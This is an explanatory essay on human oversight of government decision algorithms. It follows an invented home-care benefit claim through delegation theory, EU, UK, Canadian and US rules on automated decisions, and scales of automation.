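# Human involvement in government algorithms: whether judgement is delegated appropriately, and how to measure how much

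## What is delegated when an official uses an algorithm

Government agencies use algorithms to help decide who gets a benefit, which families a child-protection worker should visit, and whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. An algorithm here is a set of instructions that turns information about a person into an output, such as a score, a category or a proposed decision. Many of these systems involve no artificial intelligence. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Union's data protection supervisor, also counts software that applies programmed rules as automated decision-making, and the person affected often cannot tell whether a system uses such rules or artificial intelligence.

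Critics worry that government algorithms make mistakes, carry old prejudices forward or ignore individual circumstances. Governments usually answer that a human is in the loop, meaning that a person has to act before the output takes effect. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 policy documents from around the world that require or recommend some human role. Whether this addresses the critics' concerns depends on what the official still judges for herself and what she leaves to the system. Leaving a judgement to the system is delegation, even if nobody decided to delegate it.

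### One claim from start to finish

In an invented example, Daniel Pryce is 67, lives alone and has had trouble with stairs and cooking since a stroke. He applies for a home-care allowance, which the law grants to people who are at least 65, have an income below a set limit and have "a substantial need for help at home".

Legislators set the rule's age and income limit but left the last condition open, because need takes too many forms to list. An analyst at the agency or a contractor then had to put the whole rule into a form that software can run. The analyst had to decide whether "income" means last month's or last year's, and whether a man who can cook but has twice left the gas on needs help with cooking. These are questions of legal interpretation, and the analyst may never meet a claimant. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report on American public benefits,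 lists errors in translating rules into code among the risks of even the simplest systems.

The next step is to establish the facts. Pryce fills in a form, and the system retrieves his tax and pension records. Somebody chose those questions and databases. If the tax record shows more income than Pryce declared, somebody also has to judge which figure to believe. The EDPS paper gives a very similar example, in which a good eligibility system would detect the conflict, or signs of hardship that no document records, and pass the claim to a person. It adds that systems do not hand over hard cases unless they are designed to.

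The system now scores the claim and gives Pryce 41 out of 100 for need. The designers made the judgement about what to count and how heavily. If the number is a prediction, they also chose what to predict. Perhaps they chose hospital admissions because the agency had good data on those, although being likely to go to hospital is different from needing help with dinner. Real agencies also score claims for other purposes. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) describes a model at the US Social Security Administration that picks out disability claims likely to succeed, so that staff can decide them quickly.

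A score becomes a recommendation when someone sets a threshold. Here a manager has set it at 50, perhaps with the budget in mind, so the screen shows "low need: refuse". The manager or a designer also decided whether the official sees the score and the reasons for it, or only the recommendation.

The law gives the decision on a claim to an official, whose name goes on the letter. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban distinguish several parts a person can play in a single decision. The official may review the system's finished output and keep or change it, use the output as one tool in her own reasoning, or supply information and leave the final determination to the system. The first two can look identical in an office file.

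If Pryce objects, a reviewing officer or a tribunal judges whether the refusal was right. Green points out that a right to human review after a decision puts the burden on the person already harmed, who may not know of the right or have the means to use it.

Lind acts at one stage out of six. Santoro (2026) argues in an opinion piece, *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, that this is typical, and that the human reviewer tends to appear at the end of the chain, after others have fixed the objectives, the data and the trade-offs. He is mainly concerned with software that adjusts itself continuously, and his central example is a hypothetical city, but the point also applies to an ordinary benefit claim. However, legislators and managers wrote rules and designed forms long before computers, so Lind has not lost every judgement that someone else makes at an earlier stage. She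 may have lost the part that would otherwise have been hers, which is reading the facts of Pryce's life and judging whether they add up to substantial need.

### Rules, predictions and discretion

The system that scored Pryce could be one of two kinds. *Human Control and Discretion in AI-driven Decision-making in Government* (Mitrou, Janssen and Loukis, 2021) separates systems whose rules people wrote in advance from systems that extract their rules from past data. A rule-based system might add ten points if the claimant cannot climb stairs, and it always returns the same score for the same answers. A predictive system starts from records of earlier claimants whose outcomes the agency knows, finds which characteristics went with which outcomes, and applies the pattern to Pryce. If it keeps learning from new records, the same answers may earn a different score next year. It also picks up any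 bias and bad practice in the old records.

Pryce would find it easier to challenge a points formula than a prediction. He could, at least in principle, find the line in the formula that caused his claim to fail and argue that it is wrong, whereas a prediction is based on people who resemble him.

Officials may also have discretion, which is the room the law leaves them to choose between outcomes in a particular case. The age condition leaves Lind none, while "substantial need" leaves her a good deal. Green, drawing on Michael Lipsky's work on "street-level" officials such as social workers and police officers, explains that these officials have to treat everyone alike, which calls for fixed rules, but also respond to the person in front of them, which calls for discretion. Increasing one reduces the other, and no formula gives the right balance.

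Rule-based software can settle questions that the law left open, as a points formula for "substantial need" does. Mitrou and colleagues report the concern that such systems can hide discretionary power. They also report that an agency may be misusing its discretion, and so acting unlawfully, if it applies uniform criteria without regard to the particular situation. As they describe it, German administrative procedure law allows a fully automated decision only where there is a legal basis for it and no leeway in interpreting the conditions or choosing the result. On its face, that test would let a computer check Pryce's age but not decide whether his need is substantial.

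### In, on and out of the loop

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, define the human in the loop as "an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision". They concede in a footnote that this definition is problematic and that people affect these systems in many other ways, but they adopt it because it matches how regulators think. A common refinement distinguishes cases by what happens if the person does nothing. With Lind in the loop, no letter goes out until she confirms it. With Lind on the loop, letters go out automatically while she watches, and she can stop one. With the human out of the loop (some authors say "off"), letters go out with nobody watching.

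Authors draw the boundaries differently, and the published scales of automation divide the range into more levels. The EDPS paper uses "human oversight" to mean monitoring a system with the ability to intervene, which could cover Lind in either of the first two positions. All of these labels describe where a person stands in a process, not how much thinking she does there. An official in the loop who confirms two hundred refusals a day may exercise less judgement than one on the loop who stops twenty and reads them.

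### Formal and real authority

Economists studied this problem in companies well before it arose with government software. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, "the right to decide", from real authority, "the effective control over decisions". Their examples include top executives, who can reject their divisions' projects but often rubber-stamp them.

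The theory explains why a sensible boss would do this. A boss and a subordinate face several possible projects, some of them disastrous, and neither knows at first which is which. The boss finds out with probability E, which she can raise by spending more effort. The subordinate finds out with probability e. If the boss knows, she picks the project that is best for her, worth B. If only the subordinate knows, he proposes his own favourite, which on average is worth a fraction a of B to her. The closer their interests, the closer a is to 1. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, the boss can expect

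E × B + (1 − E) × e × a × B.

The second term is the rubber stamp, where an uninformed boss accepts a subordinate's proposal because choosing blindly would be worse. The subordinate then has real authority but no formal authority.

In this case, Lind is the boss and the system is the subordinate. The system produces a recommendation for every claim, so e is effectively 1, and the recommendation decides the claim whenever Lind has not fully investigated the file, which happens with probability 1 − E. If she has time to do that for one claim in ten, the recommendation decides the other nine, although she signs all ten.

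Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency lower E, and so, less obviously, does good advice. The boss's gain from finding out for herself is (1 − a × e) × B, the difference between her best choice and what the proposal would have given her anyway. If a correct decision is worth 100 and the system's proposals are worth 90 on average, Lind gains 10 by checking. If they are worth 50, she gains 50. So the better the system seems, the less reason a busy official has to check its proposals. On this view, rubber-stamping is a reasonable response to a caseload, and telling officials to be more vigilant will not change much unless they also get more time or better information. The EDPS paper reaches a similar conclusion from psychology. It borrows the term "quasi-automation" for cases where an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, which makes the process in effect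 automated even if a person makes the final decision.

The analogy is imperfect. Software, unlike a subordinate, has no interests of its own, so in Lind's office the gap between a and 1 has to represent the difference between what the system measures and what the law requires. Any interests involved are those of the managers and vendors behind the system. The model also leaves out partial knowledge, but Lind will usually know some of a file, and the score may influence how she reads the rest. Finally, Aghion and Tirole assume that the boss can always overrule the subordinate, but officials sometimes can't overrule an algorithm. Employment offices in Poland used one from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into categories of support. Advisers had the power to change a category, but the EDPS paper reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited it.

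Real authority can also move between people. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026), which applies the same distinction to workplaces generally, asks whether the worker doing a task can act on the system's output or whether the output goes to a supervisor. If Lind's manager sees every score and asks about every decision that departs from it, some of Lind's control may pass to the manager even though no one's job description changes.

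### What a yes-or-no record captures

Governments tend to record human involvement as a yes or a no. The 2024 inventory of AI uses in US federal agencies included a question about whether each system could act without direct human involvement. Das and colleagues found that the answer was "no" for more than 60% of entries. The 2025 inventory omitted the question. Australian agencies publish statements about their use of AI, and *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (2026) classifies them partly by whether AI outputs may significantly affect the public without human review.

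These answers usefully distinguish systems that act alone from those that require a person to act. But recording that a human was present only establishes formal authority, while delegation concerns real authority. The answer would be the same "no" for an official who spends an hour on each file and one who clicks through forty files in an hour. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, gives an example from recruitment in which a hiring manager clicks to reject a candidate, but the rejection is based on a low score from an automated process. A form with a field only for whether a human had acted would still be marked "yes".

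The phrase "human in the loop" can even replace better information. In the 2024 US inventory, the Department of Veterans Affairs compared a system called Nediser to a radiology resident whose draft reports a senior radiologist reviews, which at least shows who does what. Das and colleagues note that the 2025 entry replaced this comparison with the statement that the system "always requires human in the loop".

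Part of the trouble is that the human has two jobs. LOTI's *Humans in the Loop*, written for London's local councils, describes and then questions the theory that the officer both keeps a system from being considered fully automated and guards against its errors. Lind may be able to do the first job, at least on paper, by being there, but she can guard against errors only if she has real authority.

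### How much, and whether it should be so much

If an auditor could see how a decision was made, and not only who signed it, they would still have to ask how much of the outcome the system determines, which is the degree of delegation, and whether that degree is appropriate.

An official can delegate a decision to a greater or lesser degree. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026), which deals with organisations generally, models the final decision as a weighted average of the AI's recommendation and one from an independently validated process, with a weight on the AI anywhere from 0 to 1. This works well for quantities. If the AI proposes 6 hours of care a week, the other process proposes 10, and the weight is 0.75, Pryce gets 7. It works less well when the choice is to grant or refuse a claim, because those two outcomes can't be averaged. The degree of delegation then has to mean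 something like the share of claims that the recommendation settles, which takes some care to measure.

Whether judgement is delegated appropriately is a separate question from how much is delegated. Canada's federal directive on automated decisions makes appropriateness depend on the stakes. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), it requires a human to make the final decision for systems at the two highest levels of impact. This rule governs when a machine may make the final decision, but it does not show how much of a high-impact decision the human who signs it actually made.

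The system checks Pryce's age by comparing the date of birth in the civil register with today's date. Lind contributes nothing to this step, and it is hard to see an objection to delegating it fully. The law leaves no discretion on the point, anyone can redo the calculation, and an official working by hand would mostly add errors. Pryce does need a way to correct the register if it has his date of birth wrong. Similarly, *Automated decision-making* (2022), a conceptual paper, concludes that leaving the human out of the loop is the most suitable arrangement for some quick decisions.

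Suppose Lind assesses "substantial need" by visiting Pryce and reading his medical notes, and uses the score only to decide close cases. She has delegated far less than in the age check. But if the score predicts hospital admissions, she is deciding those cases by a criterion that isn't in the law, and a claimant who loses one has good grounds to complain.

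## Laws that turn on whether a human took part

Some laws on automated decisions apply only if no human took part in the decision, while others require a human to take part. An agency subject to either kind has to know what counts as taking part, but the legal texts give less guidance on this than one might expect.

A single case is enough to compare them. Lind, the official who signs decisions on home-care claims, opens Daniel Pryce's file. The screen shows his score of 41 and the recommendation "low need: refuse". She could legally grant the allowance anyway, and his medical notes are in the file, but she doesn't open them. After one minute she confirms the refusal.

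### Green's survey of oversight policies

Green sorted his 41 policy documents by the principle each relied on. Twenty, all laws or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Fourteen emphasise that the official has discretion and may disagree with the algorithm. The other seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

Lind's minute would probably satisfy the documents that restrict solely automated decisions, at least if they are read literally, because a person confirmed the refusal. It would also satisfy those that emphasise discretion, because she was free to grant the claim. Only a requirement of meaningful involvement raises the question of whether her minute was enough.

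Ten of the fourteen documents about discretion concern American risk assessments in criminal justice and child protection, and they come from the vendors, agencies and courts involved with those tools, so the group is less varied than its number suggests. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the human services department argued that its child-protection score would have few unintended harmful effects because workers were willing to use their own discretion. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, the state's supreme court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, at sentencing, provided they used discretion about each defendant. Both the department and the court treated the freedom to disagree with a score as a safeguard in itself, but Lind had that freedom and it did not help Pryce.

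None of the seven documents that require meaningful involvement defines it precisely, but Green found that they point to some common components. The official must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information without depending on the output. Lind was able to disagree. Whether she understands the score depends on her training, which the case does not specify. She clearly did not weigh all the relevant information.

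### "Solely" automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, is the best-known restriction on solely automated decisions, and Green found similar provisions from Brazil to Kenya. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a benefit has legal effects, so whether Article 22 protects Pryce depends on what counts as "solely" automated.

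An agency may still fully automate a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. A benefits agency would normally need such a law. Article 22(3) gives an express right to human intervention only under the contract and consent exceptions, so Pryce's right to a human would depend on what the authorising law contains. However, Recital 71, in the regulation's preamble, lists human intervention among the safeguards that should exist in every case.

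The rules are stricter for health data, which a score of care needs almost certainly uses. The agency would then need Pryce's explicit consent, or a law that permits the use of such data for reasons of substantial public interest. So if Lind's minute does not count as human involvement, the agency needs a legal basis for automated refusals, and it may not have one. Pryce would not need to object first, because the EU's highest court reads Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, according to *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows.

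The text of Article 22 does not settle whether the minute counts. The Article 29 Working Party, which brought together the EU's national data protection regulators, rejected the literal reading in 2018. Its guidance, which Green quotes, requires oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". Lind's confirmation looks weak by that standard, but the word "meaningful" comes from the guidance, not the regulation, and regulators' guidance does not bind a court.

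### When the score is the decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered how a score affects the decision that follows it. SCHUFA is a German company that gives lenders scores predicting whether people will repay. After SCHUFA passed on negative information about a woman the court papers call OQ, a lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and for the erasure of entries she believed were wrong. According to the judgment, SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

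The German court hearing OQ's case thought that accepting that argument would leave a gap in protection. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. If only the lender made the decision, SCHUFA would not have to provide this information, and the lender could not because it did not have it. The court also observed that the score normally determined whether and how the lender would deal with the person.

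The CJEU rejected SCHUFA's argument. According to National Law Review's *CJEU rules GDPR prohibition automated decision making applies credit scoring*, the court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score to establish, implement or terminate a contract. It left the German court to decide whether national law contained a valid exception. A valid exception was doubtful because the German legislature had regulated only the use of such scores, not their creation.

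Suppose a contractor calculated Pryce's score and sent it to Lind's agency. On the court's reasoning, the automated decision happened when the contractor produced the score, because Lind relied only on that score. Her minute at the end would not change this. To avoid this result, an agency would have to get its officials to rely less on the score, which is much harder than requiring them to click a button.

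It is less certain how far the ruling applies to government. A benefit is not a contract, although it would be odd if a person refused a loan had more protection than a person refused home care. The argument about missing information is also weaker if the same agency produces the score and makes the decision, because it can explain both. A court could then ask directly whether Lind played a real part in the decision. Regulators have shown some interest in a broad reading. DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, a legal news notice, reports that on the day of the judgment Hamburg's data protection commissioner extended the comparison to AI systems that prepare decisions for people.

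"Strongly" also has no set measure. If Lind's office follows 95 recommendations in 100, the officials may be drawing strongly on the score, or they may be reading the files and reaching the same answer. A court would need evidence about how they work to know which.

### Meaningful involvement in UK law

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten this part of it as Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", so the test now explicitly depends on the quality of Lind's involvement.

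Parliament also changed the legal consequences of making a decision without meaningful human involvement. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) described the reform as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards. In general, an organisation may now make significant decisions automatically, but it has to tell people about them and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Pryce gets those safeguards if Lind's minute does not count as meaningful human involvement; otherwise, he has to rely on whatever appeal rights benefits law gives him.

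Something close to the old prohibition still applies to Pryce, though. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a chapter of draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), explains that decisions based even partly on health data or other specially protected information are still restricted. Without his explicit consent, the agency needs both a law that requires or authorises the automated decision and a recognised ground of substantial public interest.

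The statute does not define "meaningful", but it requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The parallel provisions for law enforcement, in the *Data Protection Act 2018*, use the same test. They also let a minister make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on whether certain kinds of case count as having meaningful human involvement, which could raise or lower the standard.

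For now the most detailed account is the ICO's draft. It lists criteria that the human should apply in every decision:

- assess and review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

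Lind acted before the letter went out, and she had authority to change the result. She has trouble meeting the last criterion because she saw only a number derived from the data, and could not have judged from it whether Pryce needed substantial help at home. The draft gives an example of meaningful involvement in which an automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. Lind also took the last step, but she did not review the data first.

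The ICO also says that occasional spot checks are not enough, so a supervisor who rereads every twentieth refusal does not meet the test for the other nineteen. Entering the data does not count, and neither does designing the system, because designers work long before any decision about a particular person. Excluding design is sensible, since Pryce needs somebody to consider his own circumstances. But the test therefore leaves out the manager who set the threshold at 50, who had more effect on the outcome than Lind did.

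The draft dates from 31 March 2026, and ICO's *List of guidance in development* gives winter 2026 for the final version. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, with the same role and powers, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). On 13 November the new body still called its ADM guidance "forthcoming" in ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising. Agencies can use the draft's criteria to anticipate the regulator's view, but a court would start from the statute.

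### Rules that apply even when an official decides

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making avoids part of this problem because it covers federal departments' systems whether or not an official is involved. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it applies to any system that makes or supports an administrative decision, "including cases where there is a human in the loop". A system is covered even if it only shows an officer a score or recommends that she approve or refuse a benefit, so Lind's involvement would not exempt her department.

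The directive leaves out systems that only apply clear legal criteria, such as a minimum age of 18, so it would not cover the computer that checks whether Pryce is 65. The ICO's draft takes a similar position on rules that a person has fixed in advance, such as a shop's rule that it accepts only certain payment cards. Both authorities are trying to separate calculation from judgement, which is a better test than whether an official took part. The test still needs care, because a points formula for "substantial need" also applies fixed rules, and writing those rules took judgement.

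The directive also requires human involvement for higher-impact systems. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes a questionnaire that departments complete before using a system, with 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. The answers determine an impact level from I (little impact) to IV (very high impact). At levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision, and the process must include specific points for human intervention.

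The level assigned to Pryce's refusal depends on the department's answers. The directive associates level II with effects that are likely to be reversible and short-term, and level III with effects that are ongoing and difficult to reverse. The department could say the effects are reversible because Pryce can apply again next month, or that they are difficult to reverse because a man who goes without help after a stroke may have a fall from which he does not recover. At level II, it could fully automate the refusal. At level III it would need Lind to take part, but her minute would appear to be enough. The department's other duties, including peer review of the system and staff training, would still apply.

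In the United States, the threshold depends on how much a decision relies on the output of artificial intelligence. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued to federal agencies in April 2025, treats a use of AI as high-impact if the output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A use can qualify whether or not a human oversees the decision. The agency must then follow minimum practices, including testing before use, an impact assessment, ongoing monitoring, training, human oversight and a way for people to appeal.

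Lind considered only the score, so under this test it seems to have been a principal basis for the refusal. The wording is "a" principal basis, so the score could qualify even if she had also read the medical notes. But the agency classifies the use, and it may do so from the system's design rather than from how officials behave. The word "principal" doesn't specify how much weight a score must carry to qualify. If the manual describes the score as one factor that staff consider alongside the whole file, the agency can argue that the official's assessment is the real basis.

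### Oversight as a design requirement in the EU

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the organisations that develop high-risk systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Article 26 requires organisations using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

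The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, so it would cover Pryce's score. But Article 14 is mainly about what Lind is able to do. If the software explains the score, links to the medical notes and has a working override button, the provider may have complied fully even though she ignored all of it. Her minute is better evidence against the agency under Article 26, particularly if her workload left her no time to use the features, but that article mentions "support" without saying how much.

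Article 14 gives a number in only one part, which covers certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control. Two officials who each spent only a minute checking would still meet that number.

Under the 2024 text of the Act, these duties were to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones the start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefit decisions.

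### What the tests leave undefined

Suppose *w* is the weight of the system's output in a decision, from 0 for no influence to 1 for complete control. Read literally, "solely" covers only *w* = 1, so the smallest human contribution exempts a decision from the rule. Canada's directive covers nearly everything above 0. "Draws strongly" and "a principal basis" lie in between, but neither phrase specifies a value. The UK test does not fit on this scale, because an official who reads the whole file and then agrees with the system has been meaningfully involved even though the outcome is unchanged.

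The rules also differ in what they specify about the official's review.

| Rule | Time | Information | Competence | Power to change the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| UK Article 22A, with the ICO's draft criteria | Before the decision takes effect, with no minimum | The relevant data and factors | Training and qualifications to understand the system | Discretion and authority to alter the decision |
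| Canada's directive, levels III and IV | No minimum | Not specified for the final decision | Training, under a separate requirement | A human makes the final decision |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | No minimum | Left largely to the agency | Training | Human oversight, in a form the agency chooses |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | No minimum | A system whose output she can interpret | Competence and training | Ability to disregard, override or reverse the output |

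None of these laws sets a minimum review time, for good reason. If Pryce were 60, Lind could correctly refuse the claim in ten seconds. A fixed minimum would waste time on easy claims, and on hard ones officials could meet it just by waiting.

An agency could still compare the work with the hours available. If it takes fifteen minutes to read a file properly, Lind can read 28 in a seven-hour day. If her manager expects forty decisions a day, at least twelve people's files will get less than fifteen minutes, however well trained and conscientious she is. The ICO's criterion about relevant data implies that the agency should worry about this, but none of the tests requires it to do the calculation.

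The requirements for competence have a similar gap. To notice when the score is wrong, Lind needs to understand what 41 means and know how to assess whether a man recovering from a stroke can cook safely. A course on the scoring software would help only with the first. The ICO's draft refers to the system's logic and risks, while the AI Act refers to "necessary" competence, which leaves the agency to decide what is necessary.

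Most of the rules mention the power to change the result, probably because it is the easiest to write down. An office can easily grant that power on paper while discouraging its use, as some of the Polish employment offices did.

### The incentive to add a reviewer

Green argues that restrictions on solely automated decisions encourage agencies to adopt superficial oversight, because the laws as written don't apply if a human has even nominal involvement. The restrictions also don't cover many of the most disputed systems, in which a human already makes the final decision.

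Nominal review can save a lot of staff time. Suppose Lind's agency decides 50,000 claims a year. At one minute each, confirming the recommendations takes about 830 hours, roughly half of one employee's working year. At fifteen minutes each, it takes 12,500 hours, or a year's work for seven or eight people. If both arrangements give the agency the same legal status, it will have a strong financial reason to choose the one-minute review.

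The UK's 2026 reform has reduced this incentive in one respect, because most organisations no longer need a human to make an automated decision lawful. But they can still avoid the safeguards by claiming that a human was meaningfully involved. For agencies that use health data, the incentive is about as strong as before.

Under Canada's approach, a department cannot escape the directive by adding a reviewer, but it could instead underestimate the impact level or argue that its system involves no judgement. An American agency can call the output one factor among many. Under the AI Act, a provider may argue that a system on the high-risk list only does preparatory work and does not materially influence the decision. That exception does not apply if the system profiles people, as Pryce's does.

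Some organisations appear to misdescribe their systems, though most of the evidence comes from outside government. The ICO engaged with more than 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. Inside Privacy reports that many called their tools decision support, but the regulator's evidence suggested that often no human was meaningfully involved. The employers took part voluntarily, so the findings do not show how common the problem is. They also do not show that anyone added a reviewer to avoid the law, since some employers may have believed that a manager somewhere in the process was enough.

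The same uncertainty affects official statistics on automated decision-making (ADM). ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a survey in which only 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data reported using ADM in 2024. The regulator notes that many organisations classify their systems as decision support instead, and infers that true ADM is rare because many systems retain some human involvement. Its recruitment findings cast doubt on that inference, because if employers often apply the label wrongly, a survey that relies on their labels will undercount ADM. The document also reports that 55% of AI applications in financial firms involve ADM, of which only 2% are fully autonomous. Those respondents were evidently counting decisions with a human somewhere in the process as ADM, and the UK's legal definition is supposed to settle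 which of those decisions qualify.

### What regulators ask agencies to show

Regulators hold that nominal human involvement does not count, whatever the agency calls it. Green quotes ICO guidance from 2020, under which a decision does not escape Article 22 merely because a human has "rubber-stamped" it. As a matter of law, this answer is fair. Requiring meaningful involvement gives an agency much less incentive to set up a one-minute review if the agency expects someone to examine that review.

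The rule's value therefore depends on evidence of what the human did. The ICO's 2026 draft advises organisations to keep a record of how the human was involved in the decision. Its earlier advice was more specific. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), a law firm's summary, reviewers should have authority to override the system and be confident that they will not be penalised for doing so. Monitoring reports should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. Those reviewers' decisions may count as solely automated.

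That test needs both parts because routine agreement proves little by itself. A reviewer who carefully checks a very accurate system will also agree with it most of the time. Under the additional requirement, the organisation must show that the checking took place, which is difficult for an agency whose software records only a name, a time and a decision.

A short written reason can help, but Lind could copy the same sentence into every refusal. Better evidence would show which documents she opened, what she found in them and whether anything there pointed to a different result. The agency could also record what happened to officials who overrode the system, since that helps show whether they felt free to do so. In Pryce's case, a log of activity on the file would show that Lind opened the recommendation, did not open the medical notes and confirmed the refusal a minute later.

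## Scales that grade how much is automated

A log of Lind's minute would show how she handled one claim. An agency that wants to describe its whole system, often before anyone has used it, needs a more general measure. Engineers and scholars have proposed scales with more levels than a simple yes or no. These scales grade how much of the work the computer does, unlike Canada's impact levels, which grade how much a decision could affect someone.

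### Ten levels of automation

The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of the remote control of undersea vehicles. An operator can guide a vehicle's mechanical arm through every movement, or tell a computer to unscrew a nut and watch it do so. The scale's ten levels run from a person who gets no help to a computer that ignores the person. The table paraphrases the version that most later authors use and applies each level to Pryce's claim.

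| Level | What the computer does | In Lind's office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Lind reads the file and decides |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | The screen lists every outcome the law allows |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen lists the likeliest outcomes |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen shows "refuse", and Lind writes the letter |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Lind confirms, and the letter goes out |
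| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The letter goes out on Friday unless Lind stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The letter goes out, and Lind gets a copy |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | Lind can look up the refusal |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | Lind sees only the refusals that the software flags |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Lind has no part in the claim |

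Lind's system is at level 5. Moving it to level 6 would be one step like any other on the ten-level scale, but it would reverse what happens when she is off sick. At level 5 no letter goes out and Pryce waits, while at level 6 he gets a refusal that nobody has looked at. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that the human's role changes in kind at this point. They call level 5's approval requirement a gate and level 6's veto a switch, which correspond to having Lind in the loop and on the loop.

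The scale also includes only two parties, an operator and a computer. That is enough for a vehicle on the seabed, but in a benefits office the claimant is the person most likely to notice a wrong refusal. None of the ten levels covers what claimants learn about a decision or whether they can challenge it.

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, raises a different objection, that a single scale from human to computer assumes more automation must mean less human control. He proposes grading automation and human control separately. Software that found the entries about stairs and cooking in Pryce's medical notes would automate more of Lind's work, but it would probably leave her better able to decide the claim.

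### Grading four functions separately

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) later refined the scale in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They divided the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Each function can have its own level of automation. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020), an engineering paper, explains that these functions correspond to stages in how people process information, and that each depends on the one before.

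*Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022) applies the model to aircraft. A ground proximity warning system alerts pilots that they are flying into the ground, but the pilots must decide to pull up and do it themselves. The automatic systems replacing it take control if the pilot does not act, and the paper places them at level 7. Both kinds of system gather and analyse information automatically, but only the newer kind can also choose and act.

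*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how the Netherlands automated its student grants. Officials originally had a great deal of freedom. They phoned students to ask how they were doing and estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. In the mid-1960s they began using computers, at first to store records and print decisions. By the early 1980s the computer proposed the decisions, and the officials, who were still formally responsible, "merely pressed a button" to accept them.

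A 1986 law set out the assessment in detail. Staff now typed in the students' forms, and the computer decided each application and printed the result. An official looked at a case only if the student objected. After another reorganisation around 1996, students increasingly entered their own data and the agency used other agencies' records, so the typists' jobs began to disappear as well.

Bovens and Zouridis call the original arrangement a street-level bureaucracy, in which officials handle each case themselves. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials still handle cases in part, but always through a computer. In a system-level bureaucracy, no official handles individual cases unless someone complains or objects, and the key staff are those who design the systems.

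The table illustrates what a single grade would leave out. It compares the Dutch system of the early 1980s with an invented alternative, scoring each of the four functions 0 if people perform it, 1 if they share it with the computer, and 2 if the computer performs it.

| Function | Dutch system, early 1980s | Invented alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | 0: people collected the data | 2: the computer retrieves tax and population records |
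| Analysing | 2: the computer assessed the application | 2: the computer calculates what the family can afford |
| Choosing | 1: the computer proposed, and an official accepted or rejected | 0: an official decides |
| Acting | 2: the computer printed the decision | 1: the computer drafts a letter, and the official completes and sends it |
| Total | 5 out of 8 | 5 out of 8 |

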